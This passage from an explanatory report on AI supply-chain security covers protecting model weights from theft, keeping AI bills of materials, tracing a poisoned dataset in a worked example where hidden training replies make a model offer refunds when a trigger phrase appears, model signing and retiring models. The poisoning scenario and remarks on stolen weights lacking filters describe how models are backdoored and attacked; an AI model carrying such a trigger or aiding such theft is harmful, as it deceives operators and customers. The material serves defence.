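The higher levels would change how researchers work. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings need full access to the weights, which SL3 allows only on an isolated network. At SL4, RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they rely on so much outside code, and it calls for a security team of about 100 people with the power to block product decisions. These levels would probably slow development, which security teams at AI companies are trying to avoid as they improve protection, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

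Even a company that accepted the cost might not be able to stop a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A few of its experts thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states, while others thought SL3 would be enough against anyone. RAND also assumed the thief was a foreign government. A company whose own government wants the weights has a much harder problem, because that government can send people to the building.

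These doubts are a reason not to promise complete protection, but they are not a good reason to stop at SL3. Even the strongest states can run only a few top-priority operations. If stealing a model requires one of those operations, a state has to give up another target to do it, and most other attackers can't steal the model at all.

The remaining objection is that theft matters less when a similar model is free to download. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that name, points out that Anthropic restricts its Mythos 5 model to invited organisations, while the open model GLM 5.3 is, in the author's opinion, equally capable. If that is right, a criminal who wants help with hacking has little reason to steal Mythos 5, and keeping a model's weights secret protects the public only while that model is more capable than open ones.

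Securing the weights would still protect the developer's own service. According to the same commentary, Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, the version that Anthropic sells more widely with extra filters. Someone who stole the file would get the model without those filters. They could also use it to prepare attacks on Fable 5, since it would be a much better surrogate than GLM 5.3.

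## Keeping records of datasets and models: the AI bill of materials

A company can only protect, restore or delete the models and datasets it knows it has. Keeping track of them is hard because a team that often fine-tunes models soon has dozens of large files that differ only slightly. Testing won't reliably find a backdoor, so if a supplier reports that a dataset was poisoned, the company has to use its records to find which models were trained on it.

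### What NCSC wants organisations to record

The NCSC asks for separate records for each dataset and each model, because a model may be trained on several datasets and the same dataset may be used for several models. For a dataset, the suggested details include how it was collected, who maintains it, how sensitive it is, what it is suitable for, and simple statistics such as the number of examples with each label. For a model, they include the training datasets, a contact, the intended uses and known limits, and a hash or signature of the weights. Both records should also state how long to keep the dataset or model and how to destroy it.

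The owner of each dataset or model, ideally someone who helped create it, decides which details matter. But NCSC wants a standard format that people and programs can both read, so that a company can search all its records at once. It also warns about publishing owners' personal details. Listing a shared mailbox instead avoids this and still works after the owner changes jobs.

Most software teams already use Git for version control, but Git handles very large files poorly. Data Version Control (DVC), one of the tools NCSC mentions, keeps the data elsewhere and stores only a small file containing the data's hash in Git. GCHQ has released Bailo, its own catalogue for models, as open-source software.

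### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Suppose Marlow Systems, the invented maker of ClaimSight, also sells MailDesk, a service that helps insurers answer customers' emails. Marlow built it from an open parent model and two datasets: past emails, which staff sorted by topic, and sample replies that a contractor's staff wrote. The contractor delivered version 1 of the replies in January and version 2, with 5,000 more replies, in April.

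Marlow fine-tuned the parent to make three models. Sorter classifies emails by topic, Drafter writes replies, and Checker flags replies that promise too much. Marlow's records include these entries.

| Model | Made from | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter 4 | Parent, emails 2 | MailDesk releases 11 and 12 |
| Drafter 2 | Parent, emails 2, replies 1 | MailDesk release 11 |
| Drafter 3 | Parent, emails 2, replies 2 | MailDesk release 12 |
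| Checker 1 | Parent, replies 2 | MailDesk release 12 |

On 14 September the contractor reports that one of its writers hid about 300 poisoned examples among the replies delivered in April. They teach a model to offer a full refund whenever an email contains a certain phrase. Marlow responds in four steps:

1. It looks up the history of the replies. The writer started in March, so version 1 contains none of their work.
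2. It searches the model records for the hash of replies 2 and finds Drafter 3 and Checker 1. It also looks for anything made from those two models, such as a dataset of Drafter's answers, and finds nothing.
3. It looks up which releases used the two models. Only release 12 did, from 10 June onwards, so staff search 96 days of logs for the phrase.
4. It checks the hash of the archived Drafter 2 and puts that version back into service. Checker has no earlier version, so people read the drafts until Marlow has retrained it on replies 1.

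Sorter never learned from the replies and can keep running. The search might take an hour, but would go much worse if one record were missing.

| Missing record | What Marlow couldn't answer |
|---|---|
| The version of the replies behind each model | Whether Drafter 2 is safe to restore |
| The hash of Drafter 2 | Whether the archived file is the model it used before June |
| The models in each release | Which customers received drafts from an affected model, and when |
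| Who wrote each reply | Which replies to remove, and whether version 1 is clean |
| The parent's training data | Whether the same writer's work also reached the parent |

Marlow can prevent the first four gaps with good habits, but it can't fill the last one itself because only the parent's developer knows the answer.

### Two formats for the same list

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) puts records of datasets and models into a file that other companies' software can read. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the libraries and other parts in a program. Organisations use SBOMs to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

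Two SBOM formats now cover AI. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and its version 3.0 has one set of fields for AI models and another for datasets. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and its format for AI is called the ML-BOM. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the two have similar core features, and organisations usually choose between them based on their own priorities.

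| What Marlow needs to record | CycloneDX ML-BOM | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version and hash | Fields for every component | Fields for every package |
| Parent model | A list of ancestors in the model's entry | A separate entry linking the two models |
| Training data | A list of datasets in the model card | A separate "trained on" entry |
| Owner | Owners, stewards and custodians of data; supplier of a model | Supplier and originator |
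| Intended use and limits | Use cases and technical limitations | Intended use of data; limitations of a model |
| Sensitivity | A classification for each dataset | A confidentiality level and a flag for personal data |
| Disposal | No dedicated field | A "valid until" date but no method |

Either format could hold the links Marlow followed. To record disposal, Marlow would have to add its own fields, which another company's software probably wouldn't understand.

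*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with a list of evidence that would help someone judge a language model's security. SPDX had counterparts for many of the items on identity and evaluation, while CycloneDX had few beyond basic identity. This result depends heavily on the chosen list, since CycloneDX has a detailed section for model cards. More important, neither format had a proper field for whether loading the model could run code, for changes such as compressed weights, or for the results of tests on the running model. Someone could therefore fill in every field for a malicious pickle file without recording that loading it could run code.

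### What governments have agreed on

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its "minimum elements" for an SBOM for AI. The cyber security agencies of all seven countries, including NCSC, issued the list with the European Commission. The list has 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The elements for a model include its version, producer, hash, architecture, training methods and licence. Those for a dataset include its origin, hash, sensitivity and licence.

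The list is long but would be only moderately useful to Marlow. It mentions the parent model only as an example of what to put in a model's description, which is free text that a program can't reliably search. No element is specifically for recording which dataset trained which model, though a general element for dependencies could hold this. No element covers retention or disposal, which NCSC's own principles include.

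The agencies state that the elements are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that an optional list can't serve as a minimum. They also consider some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Friedman led earlier work on SBOMs in the US government, and in that work agreement on a short list helped companies build compatible tools. They suggest 21 fields as a starting point for discussion among developers, customers, researchers and governments. Their approach seems more practical, because a company that can't yet say which datasets it used gains little from being asked for 50 elements.

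Ordinary software still needs its own bill of materials. CISA published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) on 29 July with agencies from many other countries. The edition from the Australian co-publisher, ASD's ACSC (2026), says that these elements apply to all software and that AI systems may need additional ones.

AIBOM adoption is at an early stage. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell AIBOM tools and that more than one major contractor claims to keep AIBOMs internally. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to require and maintain an AIBOM "or equivalent documentation", which could include a well-kept spreadsheet.

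Even a perfect AIBOM would list only what a system is built from. An AI agent may connect to new tools and data sources while it works, and Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AIBOM can't capture this. To track those connections, Marlow would also need the agent's logs.

### How complete the public records are

On public hubs, developers mostly document their models in model cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, with a median length of 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models, though their quality varied widely. Many cards omit important information. Of the 500 models tested in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), about 80% had no specific information on training and 74% had none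 on evaluation.

Someone tracing a poisoned dataset needs links between models and datasets more than long descriptions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked the tags on 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. At most 7.1% therefore named both. Some models have no base model to name, so the 29.6% figure doesn't measure negligence. The tags usually give a name without a version, so Marlow couldn't have used them to determine whether Drafter 2 was safe.

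An automatic tool can turn the information on a model's page into an AIBOM, but it can't supply what the developer left out. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool writes a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54 and the highest was 69. About 73% of the files listed a licence, 39% named a dataset and 17% described technical limitations.

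The average probably makes the documentation look better than it is. The tool gives 20 points for basic fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which it fills in itself, so every model got all 20. Nearly every file also had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) were more than a placeholder. However, some of the worst results may be due to the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the models, although many model cards have a section on intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the generator extracts information may have affected the results.

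None of these figures measures whether the entries are true. *AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that a list made after a model is uploaded is reliable only if the model was trained the way its developer says. A developer could name the wrong parent model or forget a dataset, and the file would still be valid. Customers can test a claimed parent with multiple-choice questions like those Zhang and colleagues used, but checking a list of datasets is much harder.

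*AIBoMGen* proposes that the training platform write and sign the record while the model trains, including hashes of the datasets and the finished weights. Mithril Security's AICert, a response to the problem the company demonstrated with PoisonGPT, does something similar with a security chip. Such a record would be good evidence of which files went into a model, but it couldn't show that the files were clean. The developer of any parent model would also have to keep one.

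### Signing a model, step by step

Until records like these become common, a developer can at least let users check that they have the files it released. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

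1. The developer's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the files that control how the model splits text into tokens.
2. It puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user's program hashes the downloaded files, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected signer.

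Signing the whole folder is a real advantage, because attackers can do harm through a chat template or a script without touching the weights.

The developer can sign with a stored key or use Sigstore, a service for the keyless signing that LiteLLM adopted for its Docker images. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing the model during training, so that the certificate identifies the program or developer that produced it. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires, and the company can watch the public log for models an employee released under its name without permission.

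OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) names two hubs that have worked with the specification, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. In an experiment, Kaggle signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account identity, and showed visitors a "signed" status.

A status like this confirms which account uploaded a model, but users still have to check the name, because Mithril's misspelled "EleuterAI" account could have earned the same status. Abandoned names are another risk. If a hub lets a stranger register one, the stranger may also be able to sign models under it, unless the hub gives each account an identity that it never reuses. Signing with a key that the publisher stores avoids this problem, but a stored key is easier to steal.

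Signing Drafter 3 wouldn't have helped Marlow, because the model was already poisoned. Signing Drafter 2 would have been more useful, because Marlow could then have confirmed that nobody had altered the archived copy.

Insurers who use MailDesk over the internet never receive the model files, so they have no files to check. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each answer to show which version of a model wrote it. So the insurers have to trust Marlow's word that Drafter 3 is gone.

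### Who should see the list

MailDesk's AIBOM names the parent model, a detail Marlow left out of ClaimSight's press release to make transfer attacks harder. A full G7 list would also include the model's architecture, how the system prepares its inputs, and its security controls. NCSC helped write that list, but it also warns in its own principles that details of input preparation bring an attacker closer to open-box access. A developer can follow both the list and the principles only by controlling who reads the AIBOM, and the G7 agencies set no rule on that.

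Marlow has four main options.

| Who gets the list | What an insurer can do after the contractor's report | What an attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Check MailDesk immediately | The parent, datasets and software |
| Customers, under contract | Check MailDesk immediately | The same, if a customer leaks it |
| Customers, with some entries withheld | Check the visible entries and ask about the rest | Less, even after a leak |
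| Nobody outside Marlow | Ask Marlow and rely on its answer | Very little |

Publishing the full bill of materials suits an open model, because anyone can already download and study the model's files. A commercial provider can instead share the list with customers under contract, which gives them nearly the same benefit with less risk, as long as there are few enough customers to keep the list private.

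If a company withholds an entry, it should mark the gap so that readers don't assume there was nothing to list. Friedman and Leiserson call these entries "known unknowns". They expect many, because the largest developers often treat the origin of their training data as a trade secret.

They also describe a way to start without sharing any list. A contract would require the supplier to keep an internal inventory and answer questions from it, such as whether a system uses data from a particular company. The US already has a rule like this for hardware, which requires government contractors to certify that they don't use parts from three Chinese companies. Customers would have to rely on the supplier's word, although laws against false claims give the supplier a reason to be careful. The process would also be slow in an emergency, when every customer asks at once.

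Replacing names with hashes gives limited protection, because anyone can download the popular open models, compute their hashes and look for a match. Marlow could prevent such matches by adding a long secret random number to each file before hashing it. It could later give the number to an auditor to prove which model it had listed.

For MailDesk, a contract with the insurers is probably the best choice. Marlow has less reason to withhold the parent's name than to withhold its security settings, which insurers can ask an auditor to review. Marlow should also guard its internal catalogue, because an intruder could use it to find each model, its weaknesses and the people responsible for it.

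### Retiring models, data and keys

Marlow now has two poisoned models to get rid of, but it shouldn't delete every copy yet, because investigators may need Drafter 3 to reproduce the refund offers. NCSC advises organisations to consider for how long they might have to explain or defend decisions they made with a system, and whether they would need the weights, logs or training data to do so. Marlow could keep one encrypted copy offline, record when to destroy it, and delete the rest.

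The timing of deletion affects recovery too. Marlow replaced Drafter 2 on 10 June. If it had deleted old models after 90 days, it would have lost that version on 8 September, six days before the contractor's report. But each old version is another copy that a thief could steal, and models trained on customers' emails may contain personal data that Marlow can't keep indefinitely. A sensible compromise would be to keep the last version from before each new batch of data and delete the other old versions sooner.

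When the emails reach their disposal date, Marlow also has to decide what to do with the models trained on them. It can find those models with the same search it used for the poisoned replies. Copies on customers' devices are harder to reach, and NCSC says secure disposal is especially important for models that run outside controlled environments. Encrypted backups are easier to dispose of, because nobody can read them once Marlow destroys every copy of the key.

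A retired service also leaves behind passwords, API keys and accounts. Marlow should revoke each one and test that it no longer works, to avoid repeating LiteLLM's mistake with its master key.

If Marlow published any of its models on Hugging Face, it should keep the account after deleting them so that nobody else can register the name. It should also keep its records of deleted models. The records take up almost no space, and a stored hash would let Marlow recognise an exact copy of Drafter 3 if one turned up on an old server or a public hub.
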